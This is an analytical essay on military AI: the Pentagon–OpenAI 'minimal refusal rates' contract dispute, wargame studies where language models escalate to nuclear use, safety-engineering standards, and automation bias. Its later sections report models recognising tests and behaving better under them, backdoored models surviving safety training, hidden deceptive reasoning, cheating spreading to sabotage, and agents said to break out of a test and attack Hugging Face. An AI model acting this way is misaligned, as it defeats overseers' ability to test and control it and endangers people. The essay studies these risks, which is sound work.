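An updated version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, covers testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". That phrase led to a dispute over what OpenAI had agreed to. A separate page, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted this version, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

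OpenAI denied ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document seemed to be an early draft from the Pentagon, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had removed it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase did not appear "in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nobody had marked the document as a draft. When its reporters asked, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested "stray voltage or wires crossing", promised a full explanation and stopped replying. Some days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one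 would follow, but gave no date. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* notes that OpenAI didn't release the complete contract either.

The two denials agree, and government offices do sometimes release the wrong file. But Evans said "never", while the Pentagon's denial is narrower because an amended contract may no longer count as "active". The February contract has the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted the text beneath it. One page of the signed version would probably settle the matter. OpenAI's own explanation does establish that the Pentagon proposed the wording.

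What the Pentagon meant by the phrase is also uncertain. Khlaaf thought it probably referred to "little or no safeguards". The Pentagon may have meant something milder, such as a model that would summarise a captured bomb-making manual for an analyst. The consumer version of ChatGPT won't help rank targets for a drone strike, so any version built for that work would have to refuse less. The released text doesn't specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to minimise.

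This is a basic obstacle for outside researchers. One of the first things to establish about a military model is whether it keeps the public model's safeguards. In this case, even what the contract requires remains unclear after a lawsuit and statements from two spokesmen and a government lawyer.

### What Congress doesn't know

Elected officials have had similar trouble. In a letter to Hegseth dated 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had given no details of its May agreements with eight companies beyond permission for "lawful operational use", despite an earlier request in March (Warren, 2026). Warren is a Democrat and a critic of the administration, but her questions were mostly factual.

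She asked for the full terms, and asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same ones and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language that it had refused Anthropic. She also asked about the use of AI to select targets, how the department checks targeting information that AI generates, and how it compares different companies' models for the same job. She requested answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as practical.

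The Pentagon reported that more than 1.3 million of its employees had used its AI tools, writing tens of millions of prompts in five months. These figures measure how much people use the tools, but not how often the tools give correct answers.

Toh and Ayoub write that the military's inventories of its AI systems are secret, and that Congress and the public often can't find out even basic facts about which systems the military buys, how well they work and whether their use follows the laws of war.

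### What secrecy can justify

The Pentagon has good reasons to hide much of this. An enemy who knew which sources fed a targeting application could plant false signals in them. Similarly, if testers published a finding that a model overlooks missile launchers under a certain kind of netting, the enemy could use that netting. Michael's memo described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He meant this as a point against Anthropic, but it is an equally good argument for keeping a model's weaknesses secret, especially when attackers can practise attacks on the public version.

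An enemy who knew which words made a military model refuse to answer could put them in radio messages to stop the model from analysing intercepts. The Pentagon therefore has a fair case for not disclosing exactly how a model's safeguards behave, even though outsiders would like to know.

This reasoning justifies keeping secret the details that would help someone defeat a system or predict an operation: prompts, target lists, data sources, particular failures and the exact configuration of the software. Some of those details become less sensitive over time. Revealing Claude's role in the Maduro raid would have been more dangerous in January, before other countries had studied the operation, than it would be years later, though the military may want to use the same methods again.

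The argument is much weaker for the terms of the contracts. An enemy gains little from learning whether eight companies signed the same limits, and OpenAI has already published its red lines. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is public too. An enemy also gains little from knowing that a test office checked a model for targeting work, or that someone compares the model's recommendations with what the strike hit. Corporate confidentiality is a reason to withhold prices and engineering methods, but a poor reason to withhold information about what kind of work the government has bought.

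Operational security also doesn't explain why the Pentagon would withhold information from everyone outside it. Congress has procedures for reading classified material, and Anthropic held a top-secret clearance. Officials share secrets only with cleared people who need them, because each extra reader adds some risk. But a lab that has agreed to forecast the dangers of its next model has a strong case for needing to know how the last one failed. An independent researcher with a clearance could also study those failures, but couldn't publish most of them.

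The Pentagon could still publish what kind of task it tested a model on, who ran the test and what error rate it would accept. Outsiders could then argue about whether that rate was too high for a list of people to strike, without learning anything about the netting.

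## What does research on language models in crises and war show, and do the labs test for it?

Outside researchers can't see how officers use a military model, but since 2023 several teams have put the public versions of models into simulated crises, mostly to find out whether they escalate. The models often do, sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons. But the results change so much with the prompt's wording and the game's rules that it is hard to infer how the same models would behave when a real military staff used them.

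### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed of these experiments. Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, totalling 21 games and 329 turns.

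In each turn, a model first assesses the situation, including how well the opponent's past actions matched its announcements. It then predicts the opponent's next move, announces an intention, and privately chooses an action, which may differ from the announced one. Both sides choose at the same time.

The actions come from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one that the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The next eleven are diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps, and the last ten are nuclear, ending with an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored every option, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but gave the models only the descriptions.

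The side that escalates further in a turn gains territory, and a lead of five points wins the game. To simulate the confusion of war, the program sometimes replaces a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced learns that it was an accident.

A game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini illustrates how a turn works. Both leaders were told that defeat would destroy their political system, and the scenario set a limit of 20 turns. GPT-5.2 was losing by turn 19. On turn 18 it had announced a nuclear threat but ordered only a conventional assault. Gemini had identified this pattern and predicted that its own much larger nuclear force would deter GPT-5.2 from going beyond an all-out conventional war.

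GPT-5.2 announced several tactical nuclear strikes and chose the same action. In its written reasoning, it called the move "controlled" and limited the strikes to military targets in the disputed territory, away from population centres. The program then randomly generated an accident of the largest size allowed, which turned the order into an attack on the capital and cities. The game ended there, in GPT-5.2's favour.

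Payne thinks GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint. But on that turn GPT-5.2 announced the same action it chose, and Gemini couldn't see the announcement until the turn was over. The surprise may have had more to do with the approaching deadline than with a plan to deceive.

Across the tournament, he reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Claude crossed his threshold for tactical use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about a feared first strike, and accidents caused the other two. GPT-5.2 changed most between scenarios, losing every open-ended game against the other models but winning 75% of its games with a deadline.

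No model chose any of the eight concessions, though a losing side sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest option any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which the models picked 45 times (6.9% of choices).

### What the rules reward

The 95% figure probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne counts any action that scores 450 or more as tactical use, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats and final warnings rather than strikes, so a model that went straight to threatening cities would count as having used a nuclear weapon. He mentions three cases of such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

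The finding about concessions also depends on the scale's zero point, which is a return of all forces to their pre-crisis positions. In ordinary language, a leader who does this has backed down quite a lot.

The game gives the players little reason to concede more than that. Whoever escalates further gains territory, so a conciliatory move usually loses it. The briefings also encourage escalation. In one scenario, players are told that looking weak will set off "a cascade of defections" among allies. In the first-strike scenario, they are told that failure to act first means "certain destruction". Players in the game described above are told that the nuclear taboo exists for good reason but that "all options must be considered". The victory conditions don't include the number of deaths. A person who wanted to win might have played much the same way, but there were no human players for comparison.

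Payne acknowledges that the effect of deadlines is also hard to isolate, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario. Two of the four scenarios with deadlines were about national survival, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the danger rather than the deadline. But it also escalated to nuclear use in a deadline scenario about mining rights, which supports his interpretation.

GPT-5.2's average action scored 78 in the open-ended games and 200 in the games with deadlines. Whatever the cause, someone who tested it only in the open-ended games would have called it passive. This is the tournament's most useful result for anyone who approves models for military work, and it doesn't depend on how one counts a nuclear strike.

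### The earlier experiments

Research of this kind began when the Pentagon was only experimenting with language models. In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was testing five of them on military planning. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) cited that report in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* as a reason to study how such models behave. The models they tested are now outdated, but later researchers have built on their method.

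The researchers invented eight nations and let them interact for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, the same model ran all eight. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis, and the researchers ran each combination of model and starting point ten times.

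To measure escalation, they sorted the actions into six levels of severity and scored each one as 2ˣ − 4, where x is the level. De-escalation scores −2, a neutral action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear escalation 60. A nation that took one de-escalating and one violent action on the same day would score 26. Thirty de-escalating actions would be needed to cancel out one nuclear action, so a few extreme choices can dominate the average.

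GPT-3.5 escalated the most. Even without an initial crisis, its average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear actions made up about 0.2% or less of the actions taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none. Scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the team found no pattern that predicted these jumps. Over the full 14 days, though, most of the increases were not statistically significant.

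The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, was a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, and it once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The difference from GPT-4 suggests that ordinary safety training also restrains escalation, although nobody designed it for wargames. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4-Base follows instructions poorly and the team had to give it a shorter history. GPT-3.5 also escalated despite its safety training.

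*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a wargame. The 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, advised the American president during a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. In the second of the game's two moves, an AI-enabled American weapon has misfired and caused casualties among China's maritime militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated the discussions and decisions of similar teams.

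GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more advanced models were no closer to the experts. GPT-4 and GPT-4o used the AI weapon for automated targeting more often than the experts did, but all three models were more likely than the experts to hold their fire unless the other side fired first.

Among teams of human experts that began by de-escalating, 65% acted aggressively in the second move. The figure for GPT-4 was 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

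The simulated discussions were poor, with players making short statements and rarely disagreeing, even when the prompt told them to debate. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices.

Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite. They worked at IQT Labs, part of a non-profit investor that serves American intelligence agencies. They let models describe their moves freely instead of picking from a list. Two fictional countries were in a dispute over a province, and armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs when both leaders were doves, in 4 when one was a hawk, and in 14 when both were hawks.

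The results conflict less than they appear to, because the dove's description required the leader to avoid war "at all costs", while the hawk's allowed starting one. Those are goals rather than personalities, and models are trained to pursue the goals in their prompts. If this explains the difference, the goals a staff officer writes into the instructions could affect a model's advice more than any temperament it is asked to imitate.

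By 2025 some AI researchers were running much larger tests. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations in which models proved capable of catastrophic actions and deception, and stronger reasoning often increased the risk. The survey presents this as a finding about AI autonomy, and few scholars of military crises would think to look for it in a review of machine consciousness.

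Security scholars were also building tests, with help from industry. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which prepares data and evaluations for AI developers, published the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025). It tested which courses of action models recommend in foreign-policy scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended significantly more escalation than the other models tested. Models also often gave China and Russia less escalatory advice than they gave the United States and Britain. If current models still do this, American staff could get more escalatory advice than Chinese staff who ask the same model about the same crisis.

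### One model, very different answers

In August 2026, CSIS and Scale AI published another benchmark on nuclear policy, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each escalation scenario describes a crisis without naming the country, and the researchers then insert a real nuclear power, such as France or North Korea. The model can recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Eight models each answered 9,514 versions of the questions five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

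Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of the responses on escalation recommended a nuclear threat or strike, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58%.

The 1.9% from Jensen's team is a share of single answers, while Payne's 95% is a share of games in which at least one choice was a nuclear strike. His average game had about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, 45% of such games would contain at least one (1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 0.45). So the different ways of counting explain a good part of the gap, and a tendency that looks negligible in one answer can become serious over a long crisis.

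In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026), a researcher at Sorbonne University and the French computing institute INRIA, also tested single decisions, so arithmetic can't explain the difference in this comparison. Touchent gave nine models the final move of a game between two fictional nations. Only the model's side has nuclear weapons, its leaders expect it to win, and the prompt rules out retaliation. Launching always guarantees victory, even when the model's side is so far ahead that it would win anyway. GPT-5.2 was tested in this experiment and in the other two.

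| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power through a whole crisis | Reached a score of 450 or more in 64% of games, but never chose all-out nuclear war |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real country | Recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of responses on escalation |
| Touchent | Make the last move against a rival that can't retaliate | Launched in at least 93% of runs in every condition |

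None of these figures measures GPT-5.2's true propensity to use nuclear weapons. Touchent presented the task as a board game with a winning move that carried no penalty, so a high launch rate may only mean that the model plays to win. A general who read only one of these studies could conclude that GPT-5.2 was very cautious or very dangerous, depending on which one.

Much smaller changes, such as the language of the prompt, also affect how often a model launches. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning the game, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to use for all its analysis. It launched in 37% of runs when told to use Japanese and in 93% when told to use English. The instruction to use English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93% even though it added no information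 about the game.

In Japanese, the model often brought up the moral harm of a strike, which the prompt never mentioned. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is more concerned with their victims. Even in English, Sonnet launched in only 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't, though that doesn't establish that the words caused the restraint. Using Japanese made no difference to five of the nine models, most of which launched almost every time in any language.

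The framing also affected whether models would answer. Several, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused when Touchent asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A lab that tested only the direct question could conclude from a refusal that the model was safe on this subject.

Language models don't reliably give the same answer when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time they repeated a prompt, and all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. An officer who asked once would see one recommendation and a reason for it, with no sign that another run might have recommended something different. Asking several times is an easy way to check for this, though five matching answers could still all be bad advice.

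Seven of the eight models also recommended nuclear options most often when the country was North Korea. This could reflect a stereotype or a sensible judgement about what suits a weak and isolated state. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between the two.

### Playing a president and briefing one

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of such decisions. Militaries are much more likely to use a model to summarise intelligence, draft options or predict what an enemy will do. Only Jensen's team and the earlier CSIS benchmark come close to testing one of these jobs, because they have the model give advice, but they also give it a finished description of the crisis.

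None of these experiments tests for errors in what a summary emphasises or omits. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise forty reports on a neighbouring army for a general. Thirty-eight describe an annual exercise, while two mention field hospitals and blood supplies near the border. The general may mobilise if the summary opens with the blood supplies, or be surprised by an invasion if it leaves them out. Both summaries would get an escalation score of zero because neither recommends anything.

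A model's tendency to escalate might carry over to its summaries if whatever leads it to choose threats also leads it to read them into ambiguous reports. The tendency might equally disappear when the model is no longer trying to win a game. The best available clue comes from Payne's tournament, in which each model predicted its opponent's next move every turn, a task close to what an intelligence analyst does. On Payne's scale, GPT-5.2 underestimated the opponent's escalation by 43 points on average, Gemini overestimated it by 55, and Claude was off by only 6.

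If those errors persisted in real work, a general would get a reassuring forecast from one supplier's model and an alarming one from another's, based on the same evidence. They may well not persist, since the models were predicting other models in an artificial war. But forecasts are easier to test than recommendations, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right.

When models recommend actions, it is unclear which people to compare them with. Great powers have never exchanged nuclear strikes, so there is no real case to learn from, and Payne suggests that the human taboo on using nuclear weapons may look stronger than it is because every crisis so far has ended without their use. Lamparth's experts are the best human comparison in these studies, but they were also playing a game, mostly from an American perspective. When models summarize reports, the obvious comparison is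 a trained analyst with the same forty reports and the same amount of time, which is much easier to arrange.

These results are less frightening if a human decides whether to act on the model's advice, but Rivera and colleagues worried that people would come to rely on such advice and follow it with little thought, like the officer who has ten seconds for each target.

The experiments provide almost no evidence about whether models would follow humanitarian law. In Rivera's simulations, a model chooses which nation to attack but not a specific target, such as a bridge or a barracks, so it never has to distinguish civilians from combatants. Payne's models did sometimes describe their targets. GPT-5.2 wrote of avoiding population centres, while Gemini once threatened to destroy them. But the map had no hospitals on it, so the experiment couldn't test whether a model that promised to hit only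 military targets would do so.

### Who ran the experiments, and do the labs run their own?

These studies include some of the best examples of AI researchers and security scholars working together. Rivera and colleagues came from Georgia Tech, Stanford, Northeastern University and the Hoover Institution's wargaming initiative. Lamparth and colleagues came from Stanford's centres for AI safety and international security and the same Hoover initiative, and Open Philanthropy supported one of them. Max Lamparth and the wargaming scholar Jacquelyn Schneider worked on both papers. Payne, a scholar of strategy, and Touchent, a computer scientist, each worked alone.

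None of these six papers, from Rivera's to Touchent's, lists a frontier lab as an author's employer. Scale AI comes closest, since four of the seven people behind the nuclear benchmark work there and Meta has owned almost half of it since 2025. But Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject because, as Rivera and colleagues mention, it builds decision systems for the American military.

OpenAI did help in at least one case. It never sold GPT-4-Base as an ordinary product, so Rivera's team must have needed the company's permission to use the model and compare it with GPT-4. Payne had no equivalent model to compare with GPT-5.2. He suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that people prefer, but he admits that he can't prove this from outside the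 company. OpenAI could test this by running the same games on versions of the model from before and after that training.

If a lab tested its models for escalation, the system card would be the natural place to publish the results. The labs' safety frameworks have no category for escalation, so they don't require such a test, but a lab can test for more than its framework lists. The Pentagon's contracts also allow for tabletop exercises and military benchmark datasets, so a lab could have relevant results that it isn't free to publish.

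The practical obstacles to running these tests are small. Jensen's team has released its scenarios and prompts, and Payne has released his code. Running one model through the whole nuclear benchmark takes 47,570 multiple-choice answers, which is little computing for a company that serves millions of users.

A good result is harder to define for war games than for tests of help with biological weapons, where less help is better. A model that never recommended force would be a poor adviser to a country under attack, and GPT-5.2 lost every one of Payne's open-ended games against the other models because of its restraint. A lab could reasonably object to outsiders ranking its models by how rarely they mentioned nuclear weapons.

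A lab could avoid that argument by testing whether the advice stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every question and shuffling the options. A lab could also vary the language in which the model writes its analysis, as Touchent's experiment did. Telling a model to write in English more than doubled its rate of nuclear launches in that experiment, and people who disagree about deterrence can still agree that the instruction shouldn't have that effect.

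## What does safety practice lose when the two kinds of expertise stay apart?

A lab that checked whether its model's advice stays consistent still wouldn't know how many wrong answers an army can tolerate, because that depends on the task. Misreading one supply request in twenty is a nuisance, but misreading one target in twenty may get people killed. Safety engineers start from the task and ask how much failure it can tolerate. Safety staff at the labs know more about how a model can do well in tests for the wrong reasons.

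### Safe enough for what?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) makes the fullest case against the labs, arguing that AI companies have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering while weakening its standards. Its history begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later worked on civilian nuclear power. Starr thought engineers should estimate how often a technology will kill people, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide what death rate is acceptable. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people already accept in ordinary life.

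Engineers turn such a limit into a target for a particular system. On one standard scale, a safety function at the lowest of four levels may fail 1% to 10% of the times someone needs it, and one at the highest level may fail at most 0.01% of those times. The developer then writes a safety case, a document that sets out the evidence that the system meets its target.

Khlaaf and West accuse the labs of "safety revisionism". In the Google DeepMind framework they criticise, the safety case helps to set the safety target, so the company decides what counts as safe and then judges whether it has met that standard. In other documents, labs argue that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define catastrophe or give a failure rate. "Red-teaming" used to mean staging an attack on an organisation to see whether it would notice and respond. At the labs it usually means writing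 prompts to draw harmful answers out of a model. Khlaaf and West worry that a military official who has to approve a system will see these familiar terms and assume that the labs' safety work is as rigorous as the practices the terms used to describe.

They give no example of an official who made that mistake. "Weakened" also implies that someone once held language models to the old thresholds, which nobody seems to have done. Their account of how democracies set those thresholds is generous too, since governments made many decisions about nuclear weapons in secret. The narrower charge that the labs' safety frameworks don't tie their claims to an acceptable failure rate in a defined military use is easier to defend.

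After the Pentagon signed its contracts with four labs in July 2025, a reporter asked whether anyone had tested the models for military work first. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, a defence official replied that the department was following "risk management practices". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the official should have promised to test the models with the companies. Anthropic pointed to its own safety testing, a certificate for responsible AI management, and public leaderboards on which Claude did well at resisting manipulation and not making things up. These have real value, but none measures how often Claude fails at military tasks. The other three companies didn't respond.

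The later court case established that the Pentagon evaluates new Claude models before approving them, so the gap is smaller than that exchange suggests. But the Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) found in March that the companies had no mature system for testing models for high-stakes national-security work.

### Can the older methods certify a language model?

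The obvious reply to Khlaaf and West is that their methods don't work on this technology. An engineer can trace the rules in conventional software. But *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, explains that a large neural network has learned up to trillions of numbers from data, and nobody can work out its behaviour by reading them.

Testing from the outside is slow. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the minimum for the highest safety level, a tester needs about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The trials have to resemble real use, and she has to start again with each new version of the model. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) asked for the latest models within 30 days of their public release. To meet that deadline, she would need 1,000 flawless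 trials a day. A computer can run that many, but only if someone has already worked out the right answers.

Khlaaf and West would answer that an engineer should assess the whole targeting application, including the people who use it, rather than try to certify a model in the abstract. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular design of aircraft against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and no test exists for vehicles in general. Their answer is a good one, because if nobody can show that a system meets the threshold for a job, engineers normally conclude that it can't be used for that job yet.

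They are less convincing when they rule out comparisons with human performance on the grounds that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That difference is real and matters a great deal, because one model can repeat the same mistake across a whole army. But the people who already identify targets make mistakes too. If an analyst with a model harmed fewer civilians than an analyst alone, an absolute threshold that kept the model out would lead to more deaths. An army therefore needs to measure a model against both an absolute threshold and human performance.

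There is no ready-made risk limit for war either. Starr's limit was meant for ordinary people who live with a power station. Humanitarian law requires care and proportionality but sets no permitted error rate for a target list. Khlaaf and West accept that agreeing on such limits could take years or decades.

### Ten thousand objects

An invented example shows why the use matters so much. A drone surveys an area containing 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets. The model that sorts them has a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 95 of the 100 targets. Its specificity is also 95%, so it correctly passes over 95% of the other 9,900 objects and flags the remaining 495 by mistake. Only 95 of its 590 flags are correct.

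People then review the flags. The table assumes, generously, that they never throw out a real target.

| Review | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Removes 80% of false flags | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Hurried, removes 20% of false flags | 95 | 396 | 19% |

A salesman could truthfully advertise this model as 95% accurate. Yet if the officer attacked everything left after the review, four out of five strikes would hit the wrong thing when the review was hurried, and about half would even when it was careful.

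In a different area, where half of the 10,000 objects are lawful targets, the same model would correctly flag 4,750 targets and mistakenly flag 250 other objects, so 95% of its flags would be right before anyone reviewed them. In the first area, the model would need a specificity of about 99.9% for nine flags in ten to be right without review. A buyer can't tell from a benchmark score which of these situations the army will be in, and a lab that has never seen the deployment can't know either.

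Reviewing 590 flags takes one person almost 20 hours at two minutes each. At ten seconds each, the pace of the officer with twelve targets, it takes 98 minutes.

The 20% figure for a hurried review is made up, but research on automation bias gives good reason to expect poor reviewing. *Does automation bias decision-making?*, published in 1999 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes a well-known experiment in which volunteers performed a simulated flight task. Some of them had a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions, and it was very reliable but not perfect. People with the computer missed events that it failed to report, and followed its bad recommendations even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted them. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

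Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national-security context. People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the best informed. The results also depended on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent or tested. So a good benchmark score might itself make officers check less carefully, though neither experiment studied officers reviewing real target lists.

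In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says service members need to recognise when handing a decision to a machine is inappropriate. To do that, the officer in the example would need to know how rare real targets are in her area, a fact about the war that she won't find in the model's documentation.

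### What defence testers may miss

Defence testers know a lot about unreliable machines. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. CNAS says incidents like these led to decades of investment in testing, which has worked reasonably well for conventional software.

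Misalignment is a different fault from unreliability. A more capable version of an unreliable targeting system should make fewer mistakes, but if the system has learned to look for the wrong thing, a more capable version may only get better at finding it. A misaligned system's errors also tend to push in one direction and add up, whereas an unreliable system's errors may be scattered, and it may correct some of them.

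*Off Target* illustrates this with a simple game. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. A military model could fail in the same way. If army trucks always drive in convoys in the training pictures, the model might learn to flag convoys. It would score well on test pictures from the same collection, then flag an aid convoy in the next war.

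A competent defence tester would have a fair chance of catching that fault, because defence testers already insist on trials in realistic conditions. They would probably call it poor reliability, but the fix would be much the same. For faults of this kind, the distinction adds less than CNAS suggests.

AI labs' expertise adds much more to weapons testing when the model can recognise a test. A radar works the same way on a test range as anywhere else, but a language model may not. In some of Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10% for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more. A tester who didn't know this could run a trial that was realistic by the standards of older weapons and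 still get a result that made the model look safer than it was.

Anthropic researchers have also trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. These models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour. Because the researchers planted the fault, the experiment can't show how often one would arise by accident. But it gives a buyer a reason to ask how a lab trained a model, as well as how the model answers questions.

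A tester's good habits can even make deception harder to detect. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning occasionally contains a plan to deceive the user. A tester who found such a plan in any other system's logs would reject the system. But if the Pentagon rejected every model with suspicious reasoning, labs would have an incentive to train the reasoning to look clean, and the models might go on deceiving users without writing down the plan. Alignment researchers learned this from experiments, and they would not have learned it from testing aircraft or missiles.

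Much of this evidence comes from artificial situations. CNAS acknowledged in March 2026 that models had misbehaved more severely in experiments than in ordinary use. That was before July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

CNAS also argues that misalignment may be more likely in war. Its best argument is that war produces situations that no training set contains, and that an enemy will create more of them on purpose. CNAS adds that training data is full of stories in which military AI turns on its operators, and that models may pick up the pattern. Some evidence suggests that such fiction influences models, but its effect on a military deployment is a guess. CNAS itself says that little research has examined whether military settings make misaligned behaviour more common.

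### Helpful, honest and harmless

Labs have often trained their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Military work conflicts with all three, even when it is lawful. A model on a classified network has to withhold information from a user without the right clearance, which is unhelpful to that user. It may also have to help deceive an enemy about where an attack will come, or assist in the use of force, which is intended to harm someone.

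Whether military deception conflicts with a model's honesty depends partly on whom the model deceives. A model that writes fake radio traffic for a decoy unit can be completely honest with the officer who asked for it, just as a model can write a novel without lying to the novelist. It is harder to confine the deception to authorised uses. CNAS is concerned that secrecy, deception and rule-breaking could spread from authorised settings to unauthorised ones. Some evidence supports this concern, since models that learn to cheat on their training tasks can become more prone to deception and sabotage in unrelated tasks.

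A model also has to be taught which kinds of deception are lawful in war. The law of armed conflict permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information. It forbids killing or capturing an enemy by pretending to surrender or to have protected status, such as by posing as a medical unit. A rule against all deception would exclude lawful ruses, and a rule to deceive whenever an officer asks would allow war crimes. Humanitarian lawyers can explain the distinction, but few know how to train a model to keep to it under pressure. Lab researchers may know how to do that but have no reason to know the distinction exists.

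CNAS notes that leading developers have moved towards written specifications that set out whose instructions take priority and which limits apply. This suits military work better than a general instruction to be harmless. But it also means that what the specification contains matters more, because a lab that writes one without a lawyer who knows humanitarian law could make a model follow the wrong rule consistently.

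### The test office and "imperfect alignment"

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has cut staff who might have brought the two kinds of expertise together. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the armed services' testing of major weapons and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In the order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of good systems.

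Reports differ on how large the office was before the cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) gives a total staff of 94, which makes the cut about half the staff.

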